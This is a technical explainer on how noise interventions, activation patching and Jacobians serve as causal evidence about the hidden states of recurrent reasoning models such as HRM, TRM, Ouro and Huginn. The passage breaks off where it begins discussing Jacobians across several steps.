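# How noise interventions and Jacobians are used as causal evidence in recurrent reasoning models

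## What is a recurrent reasoning model, and what would show that an internal state causes its answer?

A recurrent reasoning model is a neural network that computes an answer by repeatedly applying the same weights to a hidden state, a large array of numbers that changes at every step. An ordinary language model runs its input through a fixed stack of layers once for each word it produces, and it can write out intermediate work as text. A recurrent reasoning model keeps that work in the hidden state, where people can't read it directly. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, point out that this makes such models attractive but also removes the easiest record of how they reached an answer.

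Researchers have two main tools for finding which parts of the state produce the answer. They can disturb the state mid-run, for instance by adding random noise, and record what changes. Or they can compute a Jacobian, a table of derivatives, and use it to predict the effect of a vanishingly small disturbance without making one. What either tool can establish depends a good deal on how the model's parts connect.

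### Two puzzle solvers, HRM and TRM

Much of the evidence comes from two small models. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced HRM, which has 27 million parameters (adjustable weights). *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) then simplified it into the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which has 5 million parameters in its best Sudoku version and 7 million in the version for other puzzles. HRM consists of Transformer layers, which current language models also use. It holds one vector of numbers for each position in its input, and an operation called attention lets the positions exchange information. TRM does the same on most tasks, but its best Sudoku version replaces attention with a simpler mixing layer.

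Both models learn grid puzzles from about 1,000 examples per task, with no earlier training on text. Sudoku-Extreme, which Wang and colleagues compiled, contains 9×9 puzzles on which a good solver program has to guess and backtrack 22 times on average, compared with 0.45 times for Sudoku-Bench, a recent handmade set. In Maze-Hard, the solver must find the shortest route through a 30×30 maze, and that route always has a length above 110. Each ARC-AGI task gives two or three worked examples of a transformation on coloured grids, and the solver has two attempts to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. *Selection, Reflection and Self-Refinement* (2025) counts 400 training and 400 evaluation tasks in the first edition of ARC-AGI, and 1,000 and 120 in the second. Rodrigues and Kang left ARC-AGI out of their interventions on whole states because its rule changes from task to task, which makes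 the effect of tampering with a state hard to interpret.

The model flattens each grid into a sequence with one position per cell. A hidden state has a vector of 512 numbers at each position, or 41,472 numbers for the 81 cells of a Sudoku.

HRM has two such states, the low-level state z_L and the high-level state z_H. With x for the embedded puzzle and i for the count of low-level steps, the updates are:

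z_L(i) = f_L( z_L(i−1), z_H(i−1), x )

z_H(i) = f_H( z_H(i−1), z_L(i) ) if i is a multiple of n; otherwise z_H(i) = z_H(i−1)

answer = f_O( z_H ) after the last update

Here f_L and f_H are separate four-layer networks, and f_O is the output head, which turns the vector at each cell into probabilities for that cell's digit or colour. The low-level state z_L updates at every step, with the puzzle as an input each time. The high-level state z_H updates once every n low-level steps. The output head takes only z_H as input.

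The model's loops are nested: a cycle is n low-level steps followed by one high-level update, and a segment is N cycles. The model runs up to 16 segments, each starting from the states in which the previous one ended. HRM's experiments use n = 2 and N = 2. (Wang and colleagues use T for the number of low-level steps in a cycle, while Jolicoeur-Martineau uses it for the number of cycles.) During training, Wang and colleagues compute an error at the end of each segment and stop the gradient, the signal that adjusts the weights, from flowing back into the previous segment. The states still carry forward, so a change to a state in segment 3 can alter the answer after segment 4, even though no gradient passed between those segments during training.

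TRM keeps the two states and the nesting but uses a single two-layer network f for both jobs:

z_L ← f( x + z_H + z_L ), n times over

z_H ← f( z_H + z_L ), once

Low-level and high-level updates differ only in whether the sum includes x. Jolicoeur-Martineau chose n = 6 and three cycles per segment, but the schedule varies with the task. The TRM models in *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning* (Miyanishi and Morimura, 2026) make six low-level steps per cycle on Sudoku and four on mazes and ARC-AGI.

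The names "high-level" and "low-level" come from an analogy with the brain, in which slow areas plan and fast ones fill in detail. Jolicoeur-Martineau rejects the analogy and interprets z_H as the current answer in embedded form and z_L as intermediate reasoning that does not correspond to a solution by itself. Asadulaev, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Reasoning in TRMs is Secretly a Policy Improvement Operator*, trace this division to the training. The error depends on what the output head reads from z_H, so training pushes z_H towards the form of a valid answer. Training shapes z_L only indirectly, through its effect on z_H, so z_L can take whatever form helps. This is a good reason to expect an answer in z_H, but it does not show which cells of z_H matter, at which step, or how far a change in one of them spreads. Miyanishi and Morimura accordingly treat it as a hypothesis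 that z_H corresponds to global planning.

### Looped language models

Ouro and Huginn apply the same idea to text. Ouro, introduced in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), passes its input through one stack of Transformer layers four times. The 1.4-billion-parameter version has 24 layers, and the 2.6-billion version has 48, which the team made by duplicating the 24 partway through training. After every pass, an output head predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), and an exit gate computes a probability of stopping there. Huginn, introduced in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025), has 3.5 billion parameters in three parts. Two prelude layers turn the text into an embedding e, a core of four layers is repeated, and two coda layers turn the final state into a prediction. The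 core starts from a random state s(0) and computes s(i) = R( e, s(i−1) ) for as many steps as the user chooses. In training, the number of steps varied at random around a mean of 32. Huginn receives e again at every step, as HRM and TRM receive x, whereas Ouro receives its input once, before the first pass, and then works only from its state. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) identifies this difference, which matters for any experiment on the models' states.

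### Unrolling the loop

A loop conceals how many separate events a run contains. To unroll it, one writes the repeated block out once for every time it runs and joins each copy to the next. The copies share their weights, but each receives a different state and so computes something different. A single HRM segment then becomes a chain of six updates:

z_L → z_L → z_H → z_L → z_L → z_H

Blayney and colleagues call each execution of a layer a virtual layer, so that two layers repeated eight times make 16 of them. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) unrolls Huginn in the same way, into 2 + 4r + 2 blocks for r steps of the core. The chains get long:

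| Model | Repeated part | Applications in a full run | Where the input enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | two 4-layer networks | 64 low-level and 32 high-level updates, over 16 segments | every low-level update |
| TRM (n = 6) | one 2-layer network | 288 low-level and 48 high-level updates, over 16 segments | every low-level update |
| Ouro, 2.6 billion | stack of 48 layers | 4 passes, or 192 virtual layers | before the first pass |
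| Huginn | core of 4 layers | 32 steps give 128 virtual layers in the core | every step |

The phrase "the low-level state at the centre cell" is thus ambiguous, because in a full HRM run it covers 64 successive vectors, any of which could matter when the others do not. Researchers who intervene on a state have to specify a position (a cell or a token), a state (z_H or z_L, or in a language model the layer within the stack) and a step. For HRM and TRM, specifying the step means giving a segment, a cycle and a place within the cycle. Miyanishi and Morimura count from zero, so their label H1L1 refers to the second low-level step of the second cycle. Editing the weights is much less precise, because it changes every copy of the block at once and cannot separate early use from late use.

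The unrolled chain also lets us predict the effects of some interventions without running an experiment. Because z_L has no direct connection to the output head, it can affect the answer only through a later high-level update. Scrambling z_L after the final high-level update of the final segment therefore cannot change the answer. Scrambling z_H at that same point directly changes the output head's input, and no later step can dampen or amplify the change.

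### Information and causation

If a researcher says that z_L at some step "represents" the route through a maze, they could mean that the state contains information about the route, that it affects later states, or that it affects the answer. These claims are easy to confuse, but they need different evidence.

To test whether a state contains certain information, researchers usually train a probe, a small and often linear classifier that predicts some property from recorded states, such as whether row 3 of a Sudoku contains a repeated digit. If the probe succeeds on puzzles that were not in its training data, the states contain that information, but this doesn't show that the model uses it.

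A toy model with three numbers shows that a state can contain the answer and affect later states without affecting the output. At every step the model keeps a, copies a into b, and copies the old b into c. After the last step it outputs a. If a starts at 7, all three numbers are 7 a few steps later, and a probe on b recovers the answer every time. If we then set b to 3 in the middle of a run, c becomes 3 at the next step, so b does affect a later state. But at that same step b is copied from a again and returns to 7, and the output is still 7 because a never changed. Recording more undisturbed runs would not reveal that b has no effect on the output, because a and b agree in all of them.

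In a real model, too, the state at one step and the final answer are both computed from the same input with the same weights, so they will correlate whether or not the answer depends on that state. Wang and colleagues, for example, decode a provisional solution at each step by running the high-level module once more on the current states and applying the output head. The decoded solutions look like search, and in Sudoku like backtracking, but Wang and colleagues say that definitively identifying the underlying algorithm is beyond their scope. Miyanishi and Morimura class such decoded grids as observational because they help researchers choose where to look but don't show which positions influence later updates.

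### Interventions, patching and noise

An intervention tests whether an internal state affects the answer or is only correlated with it. The researcher changes the state during a run, for example by replacing the vector at row 4, column 5 of z_L with zeros at H1L1, and lets the rest of the computation proceed as usual. The researcher then compares this run with an unchanged run on the same puzzle with the same weights. If everything else is identical, any later difference between the two runs comes from the change. Huginn draws a random starting state, so both runs must use the same draw. HRM's halting mechanism and Ouro's exit gate depend on the hidden state, so a disturbance could alter the answer merely by making the model stop earlier, which is one reason to run both cases for the same number of steps.

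The measured effect on the output also depends on how the output is scored. If a Sudoku solution has one wrong cell, 80 of its 81 cells are correct, or nearly 99%, but the puzzle is unsolved.

Activation patching replaces an internal activation (the value of a state during a run) with one from another run. For example, a researcher can run the model on puzzle A and save z_H after the second cycle, then run it on puzzle B and paste the saved state in at the same place. Rodrigues and Kang patch this way, using states from other puzzles, but Miyanishi and Morimura's "finite-noise activation patching" adds random numbers to the activation at one site and measures what changes later. A state from another puzzle carries specific content that is wrong for the current one, so swapping it in tests whether that content appears in the output, whereas noise only corrupts what was there. This report therefore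 uses *donor patching* for replacing a state with the state the same model had on a different input, and *finite-noise patching* for adding noise. "Finite" means that the noise has a definite size, such as a standard deviation of 0.5 for the random draw added to each of the 512 numbers at one cell. Choosing that size is a separate problem.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Removing a state's content tests whether the state is necessary. If the model fails to solve a puzzle it otherwise solves when z_H is zeroed at a certain step, then the solution depended on something z_H held at that step. To test whether a state is sufficient, researchers insert its content into another run. If pasting z_H from puzzle A into a run on puzzle B makes the model output A's solution, then that state was enough to produce A's solution in the new run.

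Each result holds for particular inputs, a particular step and a particular replacement, all of which the shorthand "z_H is necessary" leaves out. Negative results are easier to misread than positive ones. Suppose the toy model instead outputs the larger of a and b, and both are 7 after the last step. Setting either one to 0 leaves the output at 7, but setting both to 0 drops it to 0. Someone testing one number at a time would conclude that neither is necessary, although the model needs at least one of them to output 7. In a recurrent model, later steps may also rebuild what the researcher removed, which researchers call self-repair. The first toy model rebuilt b this way, and HRM, TRM and Huginn still have access to the original input, from which they could rebuild what was removed.

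A drop in accuracy after a state is replaced with zeros is weak evidence that the state stored the answer. The network may never have encountered a block of zeros in training, so accuracy can collapse because the next update cannot handle that input. Donor patching avoids some of this problem because the pasted state is one the model does produce. In HRM and TRM, however, puzzle B's clues keep entering at each low-level update and compete with the donor state from puzzle A. If A's solution fails to appear, the donor state may have lacked it, or later updates may have overwritten it.

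### Jacobians, fixed points and basins

A Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of a later state with respect to an earlier one. If each state is a single number, the Jacobian is an ordinary derivative. It approximates the effect of a small change well but can be far off for a large one. For example, if a step squares its input, the derivative at 3 is 6, which predicts that increasing the input by 0.01 raises the output by 0.06. The actual rise is 0.0601. For an increase of 2, the predicted rise is 12, but the actual rise is 16. If the states contain many numbers, the matrix has one entry for each pair of input and output numbers. From one Sudoku-sized state to the next, that is about 1.7 billion entries, so researchers usually work with summaries or selected blocks.

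Unlike a probe, a Jacobian describes how a later state responds when an earlier one changes. In the toy example, its entry for b's influence on the output would correctly have been zero. But a Jacobian only describes the response to an infinitesimal change. Any claim about removing, replacing or noticeably disturbing a state is an extrapolation that an actual intervention has to confirm.

Unlike a single pass through a network, repeated passes may bring the state to a fixed point, which is a state that a further step leaves unchanged. For example, under the update s ← (3s − s³)/2, a state that starts at 0.5 moves to 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and on towards the fixed point at 1. A state that starts at −0.5 moves towards −1 in the same way. The basin of a fixed point is the set of states from which the model settles on it, so 0.5 is in the basin of 1 and −0.5 is in the basin of −1. In a looped language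 model, the state keeps changing from layer to layer inside the block even when the loop as a whole has settled. Blayney and colleagues prove that each layer then has its own fixed point, so testing whether the model has settled requires comparing the state at the same layer on successive passes.

A given model may not settle to a fixed point. Wang and colleagues justify a shortcut in HRM's training by assuming that its states do. Jolicoeur-Martineau objects that this isn't guaranteed, and that the model makes only four updates before the shortcut applies.

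When a model does settle, the effect of a disturbance on its final state depends on whether the disturbance moves the state into a different basin. In the example, if s is moved from 0.9 to 0.3, the following steps return it to 1, but if it is moved slightly further, to −0.1, it ends at −1. Geiping and colleagues built Huginn with random starting states and repeated input partly to encourage path independence, which means that the model reaches the same final state from any start. Given enough steps, a perfectly path-independent model would recover from any disturbance to its early states. Zeroing those states would then leave the answer unchanged, even if all of the computation in the undisturbed run had passed through them.

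## How is a noise experiment run, and how much does the result depend on the noise?

The noise experiments on HRM and TRM adapt causal tracing, which Meng, Bau and colleagues devised in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) to find where a language model recalls a fact. They worked mainly with GPT-2 XL, an ordinary language model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. A typical prompt was "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle".

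### Causal tracing

Causal tracing takes three runs. In the clean run, the researchers save every hidden state. In the corrupted run, they add Gaussian noise (random numbers drawn from a bell curve) to the embeddings of the words that name the subject, so the model loses information about the Space Needle and usually gets the answer wrong. The third run uses the same corrupted input, but the researchers replace the hidden state at one token and one layer with the saved clean one. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that single state carried enough information to restore the answer.

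Across 1,000 prompts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly, the noise cut the average probability of the right token from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring one state, at the last token of the subject's name in layer 15, recovered 8.7 percentage points, a little under half the loss.

Meng and colleagues gave the noise a standard deviation three times that of the token embeddings and repeated each prompt with ten random draws. When they reduced the noise to one standard deviation, the corrupted run stayed so close to the clean one that little was left to restore. Uniform noise, and Gaussian noise with the mean and covariance of real embeddings, both did enough damage for tracing but produced smaller effects. Later work still uses the factor of three, including *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which applies it to models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left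 to right.

### Restoring one state or damaging one state

Causal tracing corrupts the input and restores the original activation at one site. The experiments on HRM and TRM instead leave the input intact, corrupt the activation at one site and track the effects. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) calls the first method denoising and the second noising, even when the corrupted activation isn't made with random noise. Denoising is used to find states that are sufficient to restore a behaviour, and noising to find states that are necessary to maintain it.

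Damaging and restoring can give opposite results on the same model. In the earlier toy model, which outputs the larger of a and b (both 7), damaging one number at a time made neither look important. But if we set both to 0 and restore one, the output returns to 7, so each looks important. The pattern reverses for a model that outputs the smaller of the two. Damaging either number lowers the output to 0, but after both are set to 0, restoring only one leaves the output at 0.

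The natural way to learn how far one Sudoku cell's influence reaches is to apply noise to that cell alone. Everything else starts without noise, so any change at another cell must have come from the noised cell.

### The finite-noise protocol

Miyanishi and Morimura choose a source cell v, a state and step at which to inject the noise (written a), and a state and step at which to record the result (written b). They run the model once untouched. In the second run they add σ_a·ε to the vector at the source cell, where ε is a list of 512 independent random numbers with standard deviation 1 and σ_a sets the size. The rest of the run proceeds as usual, and at every cell u they compute

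A(u, v) = ‖ z_b[u] in the noisy run − z_b[u] in the clean run ‖

The double bars stand for the length of a vector: square the 512 differences, add them up and take the square root. With each cell as the source in turn, this gives a square map of influence, 81 by 81 for Sudoku. The locality score then condenses each source's part of the map into one number:

L(v) = (sum of A(u, v) over the cells u in the neighbourhood of v) / (sum of A(u, v) over all valid cells u)

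The neighbourhood of each source is fixed before anything is measured. In a maze, it contains the cells on the solution path at most one step from the source. In Sudoku, it is the source's 3×3 box, and in ARC-AGI, it is the connected patch of same-coloured cells containing the source. Sources that cause no change anywhere are left out of the average because their score would be zero divided by zero.

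Miyanishi and Morimura call each pairing of a and b a channel. The within-L and within-H channels each stay within one state and one cycle, while cross-cycle channels follow a disturbance into a later cycle. They inject the noise late in the schedule, at H1L1 in HRM, at H2L3 in TRM on mazes and ARC-AGI, and at H2L5 in TRM on Sudoku. Their results cover 50 mazes, 30 Sudokus and 30 ARC-AGI examples per model.

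A score is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the cells counts as local. The baseline is the score that a change spread evenly over all cells would get with neighbourhoods of the same size. It is 9/81, or 0.111, for Sudoku and 0.026 for mazes, about what three cells on a path of 115 would give. The baseline is higher for ARC-AGI, at 0.384 in the HRM experiments and 0.314 in the TRM experiments, because a single object often takes up a large part of the coloured cells. A score of 0.35 would therefore be over thirteen times the baseline in a maze, but below the baseline for HRM on ARC-AGI.

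### A worked score

Suppose a corridor has five cells and we add noise to the middle one. The changes, from left to right, are 0.1, 0.5, 1.2, 0.4 and 0.2. The neighbourhood is the middle cell and the cells on either side of it, which together changed by 0.5 + 1.2 + 0.4 = 2.1. The total change is 2.4, so the score is 2.1/2.4 = 0.875. The baseline is the score if all five cells changed equally, which is 3/5 = 0.6. The score is higher than the baseline, so the influence is more local than an even spread.

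Half of the total change is at the source cell itself. This is expected because the noise was added there, and a Transformer layer adds its output to its input, so part of the noise passes straight through. If we leave the source out, the two neighbours hold 0.9 of the remaining 1.2, a score of 0.75 against a baseline of 2/4 = 0.5. The conclusion still holds in this example, but it might not in others. If the only change were 2.4 at the source, the score would be 1 even though no other cell had received anything. A high score can therefore mean either that the model passes information to nearby cells or that it doesn't pass the disturbance on at all, and only the full map shows which.

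The score also ignores magnitude, so a disturbance that matters can get the same score as one with a negligible effect on the model. Dividing all five changes by 1,000 gives 0.0001, 0.0005, 0.0012, 0.0004 and 0.0002, but the score is still 0.875.

### Self-drop and dilution

Miyanishi and Morimura check that the noise had an effect worth mapping by measuring the self-drop, the fall in accuracy at the cell they disturbed. For mazes and Sudoku, they set the noise size σ so that the self-drop at a probe position is roughly 30%. They choose σ independently of the locality score. Otherwise, one could try several noise sizes and keep the one with the most striking map.

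It makes sense to aim for a self-drop in the middle of the range. If the self-drop is near zero, there is no damage to trace, which is the problem Meng and colleagues had with noise of one standard deviation. If the noise destroys the prediction, accuracy can't fall any further, so stronger and weaker influences become hard to tell apart.

Self-drop also helps prevent a misreading of a second measurement, which Miyanishi and Morimura make for mazes and Sudoku. They move the noise away from a target cell and record the drop in the target's accuracy at each distance as a fraction of the self-drop. Suppose accuracy at the target falls by 30 percentage points when the noise is in the target cell and by 6 when it is far away. The ratio is 0.2, so the influence fades with distance. If in another channel accuracy falls by 1 point in both cases, the ratio is 1, which looks like full-strength influence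 across the whole grid even though the noise has little effect anywhere. Miyanishi and Morimura call this dilution. They treat a channel with a self-drop below 0.1 as diluted, and they also plot the raw drops, which show the problem directly.

The ARC-AGI experiments use a different rule, setting the signal-to-noise ratio to 1, which usually means that the noise is as large as the activation it disturbs. This rule fixes the relative size of the noise but doesn't guarantee any particular loss of accuracy, and the main self-drop plots cover only mazes and Sudoku. Any difference in locality between ARC-AGI and the other two tasks could therefore come from the noise calibration as well as from the puzzles.

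Comparing z_H with z_L raises a similar problem. A researcher can add noise of the same σ to both states, but this may damage one much more than the other. The researcher can instead tune the noise until both have the same self-drop, but then the two states receive different amounts of noise. Either choice is defensible, but the claim that z_H is more local than z_L could be true under one and false under the other.

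### A changed state is not a changed answer

The locality score measures change in hidden states, which may not alter any digit or any step of the route. If the output head is linear and turns the 512 numbers at a cell into scores for ten or so symbols, at least 500 independent directions of change in that vector have no effect on the scores. A disturbance could move a distant cell's state far in those directions, raising that cell's share of the total change without changing its prediction.

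A change that the output head doesn't respond to may still matter later, since further updates can turn it into one that the head does respond to. The locality score alone can't show that this happens. Self-drop links the noise to the answer only at the source cell, and the accuracy curves over distance extend that link to other cells in mazes and Sudoku. These curves support claims about the solution better than the locality scores do.

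### Changing the amount of noise

Measuring at a single calibrated noise size gives one map, and the map might be different at another size. The most direct evidence of how different comes from a study of ordinary language models, *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026). The study examined circuits, small sets of connections inside a network that researchers single out as responsible for some behaviour. To find a circuit, researchers score each connection by how much the output changes when the connection's activation takes the value it would have under a corrupted input, then keep the connections with high scores.

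One experiment on GPT-2 small created the corrupted input by adding Gaussian noise to the token embeddings, at nine amplitudes between 0.01 and 5. It compared the resulting circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. For example, two circuits of 20 connections each, with 10 in common, score 10/30, or 0.33. Both the circuits' overlap and their error in reproducing the full model's output changed with the amplitude. The standard deviation of the overlap, relative to its mean, was highest near an amplitude of 0.2.

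Méloux and colleagues treat the noise amplitude as part of the research question. Small noise shows which components carry the effect of a slight deviation in the input, while large noise shows which carry the effect of a drastic one, and the two sets may differ. They recommend testing a range of amplitudes and reporting how the result changes.

Some of this instability comes from Méloux and colleagues' method and may not carry over to locality scores. Their circuit search relies on gradient-based approximations, which add error, and applies a cutoff, so a connection whose score shifts slightly can enter or leave the circuit. The locality score is computed from actual runs and has no cutoff. However, when they computed the effects of connections in GPT-2 small exactly, without gradients or a cutoff, the standard deviation across inputs was still often close to half the mean, whereas with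 the simplest gradient approximation it often exceeded the mean. Part of the variability therefore comes from patching itself. Miyanishi and Morimura's confidence intervals describe variation at the noise size they chose, and a different σ could move the whole interval.

### Noise or a natural replacement

A researcher can also corrupt an input by replacing part of it with realistic text instead of adding noise. Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared the two methods within causal tracing in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. They either added noise to the subject, as Meng and colleagues had, or replaced it with a similar subject of the same token length, changing "The Eiffel Tower is in" to "The Colosseum is in".

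Zhang and Nanda compared noise with replacement on 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL. Noise produced a clear peak of importance around layer 16 that was hardly visible under replacement. The peak was two to five times higher under noise, depending on how many adjacent layers they restored together. They do not conclude that the noise result was an illusion, and replacement gave the sharper peak on some arithmetic tasks in another model, GPT-J. Still, someone using only noise would have reached a different conclusion about where GPT-2 XL recalls facts than someone using only replacement.

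Zhang and Nanda's second experiment suggests a reason. GPT-2 small can complete "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary", and earlier work had identified the attention heads it uses to do so. Attention heads are components that move information between tokens, and one group of them, the name movers, copies the right name to the output. On 500 clean prompts, the name movers gave an average of 0.58 of their attention to the right name. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary", these heads behaved normally, but with the two names' roles exchanged. When they added noise to that token instead, the attention split, with 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. The noise had removed the information about which name was repeated and also disrupted the heads that use it.

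Another group of heads largely determines where the name movers attend. Restoring this group's clean outputs brought back the full preference for the right name under replacement (1.04, where 1 is complete recovery) but only about half of it under noise (0.49), which confirmed the difference between the two methods. Noise also made one early head appear harmful to the task, although that head helps on clean prompts.

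The same worry applies to HRM and TRM. If noise in a cell makes the next update behave in ways it never does in normal use, the map shows where damage travels in a malfunctioning network, which may differ from where information travels in a working one. Zhang and Nanda call their evidence tentative, and it comes from adding noise of three standard deviations to the input of a language model, so the noise level at which a small puzzle solver starts to malfunction has to be measured in the puzzle solver itself.

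### Activations outside their normal range

Realistic replacements don't remove the problem entirely. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) examines three common interventions that use no random noise, including one that shifts activations along the average difference between two groups of inputs. The study compares altered activations with natural ones using the Earth Mover's Distance, which is roughly the least movement needed to turn one cloud of points into the other. For all three interventions, this distance was larger than the distance between two sets of natural activations, even where the model behaved as intended.

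Researchers can check how much an intervention changes an activation. In experiments on Gemma 3, a Google language model, *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports, for each intervention, the cosine similarity between the altered and original activations and the ratio of their lengths. Cosine similarity is 1 if the activations point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The similarities exceeded 0.99 and the ratios stayed between 0.91 and 1.10, close to the range that occurs naturally from trial to trial.

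In the same study, patching one token recovered 24.3% of the model's stated confidence, while patching the next token, used as a control, recovered almost none (−1.4%). The altered activations were equally similar to the originals at both positions (0.999). If the effect had come merely from pushing activations out of range, it should have appeared at both.

By this standard, a signal-to-noise ratio of 1 is a very large intervention. In 512 dimensions, a random vector is almost always nearly at right angles to any given vector, so adding noise as long as the activation itself produces a vector about 1.41 times as long as the original, with a cosine similarity to it of about 0.71. The thresholds from Gemma 3 don't transfer directly, though, because its activations are very similar across trials. In a Sudoku solver, the vector at one cell may differ widely depending on whether that cell holds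 a 2 or a 9. The noisy vector would need to be compared with the vectors that the same model produces at that cell and step on many other puzzles.

### What normalisation does to the noise

Normalisation also affects noise experiments in TRM. *Steering Recurrent Reasoners at Inference Time with Readout Feedback* (Kamiya, Koyama and colleagues, 2026) points out that each TRM update ends by rescaling the vector at every cell so that the mean of its squared numbers is 1. Every state therefore lies on a sphere of radius √512, or about 22.6, so the model can change a state's direction but not its length.

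Noise added after an update takes the state off this sphere. With σ = 0.5 the vector becomes about 12% longer than any state the model produces, so the next update receives an input of unfamiliar size. That update then normalises its own output, and the extra length disappears. Only a change of direction can last. The geometry of adding noise to a vector on the sphere and rescaling it gives these typical values:

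| Noise σ | Length before rescaling, relative to the clean state | Cosine similarity to the clean state | Distance from the clean state after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.005 | 0.995 | 2.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.12 | 0.89 | 10.4 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 17.3 |
| 3 | 3.16 | 0.32 | 26.5 |
| 10 | 10.05 | 0.10 | 30.4 |

Besides rescaling, the real update also mixes in the other state and usually the puzzle, but the limit on distance still applies to its output. Raising σ from 0.1 to 0.5 more than quadruples the displacement, whereas raising it from 3 to 10 adds only 15%. Once σ is large enough, the state points in a random direction, about 32 away from the original, and more noise can't make it more random.

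This ceiling can change the locality score by itself. In the corridor example, the changes were 0.1, 0.5, 1.2, 0.4 and 0.2. If much stronger noise would multiply them by 100, to 10, 50, 120, 40 and 20, but no cell can move more than 32, the recorded changes are 10, 32, 32, 32 and 20. The score falls from 0.875 to 96/126, or 0.76. The influence looks more global because the source and its neighbours have hit the ceiling and the outer cells have not, even though the model's connections are the same. The example is crude, but it shows why a difference in locality between two noise sizes, or between two states with different calibrations, need not reflect a difference in how the model passes information.

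A simple precaution is to rescale the noisy vector to its original length before the run continues, so that the experiment tests only a change of direction. The new direction may still be one that the model never produces.

Kamiya and colleagues improve a trained model's answers by pushing the states of different cells apart during the run. In TRM, this raised the share of Sudokus solved from 68.4% to 74.2%. To check whether any push of that strength would help, they also tried random directions of matched length. In three of their combinations of model and task, the random pushes scored 4 to 11 percentage points lower than the real method. The effect therefore depends on the direction of the push, which is random in Gaussian noise. On average, a random vector in 512 dimensions has only about 4% of its length along any one chosen direction. If a cell's digit depends on a few directions, the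 noise must be large overall to disturb them noticeably, and most of it goes into directions that don't affect the digit.

### Several draws and a range of sizes

Because the noise direction is random, a single draw is also unreliable. Suppose the answer at a cell depends on a single direction. In about 38% of draws, the noise along that direction will be within half a standard deviation of zero, and the cell may look unimportant. If the answer changes only when the state moves one way along that direction, about half of all draws will move it the other way and have no effect. Averaging over many puzzles hides this variation without measuring it. Repeating the experiment on the same cell of the same puzzle with fresh noise shows how much of the spread comes from the draw and how much from the puzzle.

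In *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) ran a thorough noise experiment on a model that names pictures, comparing its errors with those of stroke patients. They used ten noise levels with 50 draws each, and also varied the layer and the share of units affected. They then split the draws into two halves, and the model's results on each picture correlated above 0.998 between them. They added the noise to the model's weights rather than its states, so HRM or TRM may need a different number of draws. High agreement between halves shows only that random variation between draws has averaged out. If noise systematically exaggerates one layer's importance, it will do so in both halves.

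Experiments need a range of noise sizes because the response may not be proportional to the noise. With very small noise, the response approaches the regime that a Jacobian describes. Somewhat larger noise may have little effect on the final state until it moves the state into another basin, and then the answer changes abruptly. With very large noise, the effect reaches the ceiling. A researcher can't tell which regime applies from a single noise size, but plotting self-drop and locality against σ can show it. A locality result that holds over a wide range of σ is much more convincing than one that appears at a single value.

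The amount of computation is manageable for models this small. Adding noise to each of a Sudoku's 81 cells in turn, with ten draws at each of six noise sizes, takes 81 × 10 × 6 = 4,860 noisy runs per puzzle, or 145,800 for 30 puzzles.

### Why use noise at all?

Despite these problems, noise has the practical advantage of needing no matched input. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacement whenever possible, but accept noise where no analogous token exists or where the two inputs don't line up token by token. Matched inputs are often hard to find for puzzles. Changing one clue in a Sudoku usually leaves it with no solution, and moving one wall in a maze may send the shortest route through a different part of the grid. There may be no realistic input that differs from the original only at the cell of interest.

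Noise also gives every cell a push of the same expected size, which a map of distances requires. By contrast, if a researcher swaps in a state from another puzzle and the cell holds a 7 in both, the swap may change almost nothing, and the cell will seem to have no influence. Adding noise also doesn't require a theory of what the state contains. Yang and colleagues add that noise, unlike zeroing, can be increased gradually. They also argue that it preserves the statistical structure of activations, but Zhang and Nanda's results on the name movers show that this isn't guaranteed.

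For Sudoku, there is at least one natural alternative to noise. Swapping all the 3s and 7s in a puzzle gives another valid puzzle with the same layout and logic, so an experimenter could replace the vector at one cell in the original with the vector at the same cell in the swapped puzzle. If the two methods agreed about how far a cell's influence reaches, the noise map would be far more credible. Noise is harder to avoid in mazes because they have no symbols to swap in this way.

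## What does a Jacobian measure, and when does it predict the effect of a finite change?

A Jacobian describes the limit of a noise experiment as the noise shrinks toward zero, and software can compute it from an undisturbed run. The two methods should therefore agree if the noise is small enough. The required noise level depends on the model, and it can be very low in a model that repeats its update dozens of times.

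### From one cell to another

With 512 numbers at each cell, the Jacobian from cell v at one step to cell u at a later step is a 512 × 512 matrix. Miyanishi and Morimura reduce this matrix to its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries:

K[u, v] = ‖ ∂z_b[u] / ∂z_a[v] ‖_F

As in the noise experiments, a stands for the state and step at the source, and b for those at the target. Computing K for every pair of cells gives an influence kernel, an 81 × 81 table that condenses the 1.7 billion derivatives between two Sudoku states.

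The Frobenius norm doesn't measure how the effect of a push depends on its direction. Suppose each cell held only two numbers. A matrix that multiplies the first number by 3 and the second by 4 has a norm of 5, and so does a matrix that multiplies the first by 5 and erases the second. Random pushes cause the same average squared change under both matrices, but if only the second number is pushed, the first matrix quadruples the push and the other erases it.

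To a first approximation, a push can cause a change no longer than the norm times the length of the push. *Beyond Confidence* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this limit to estimate how far a language model's final hidden state can move before the model's output probabilities change by more than a set tolerance. The estimate assumes that the derivatives stay roughly the same over that distance.

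### Influence over many steps

By the chain rule, the Jacobian across several steps is the product of the Jacobians of the single steps:

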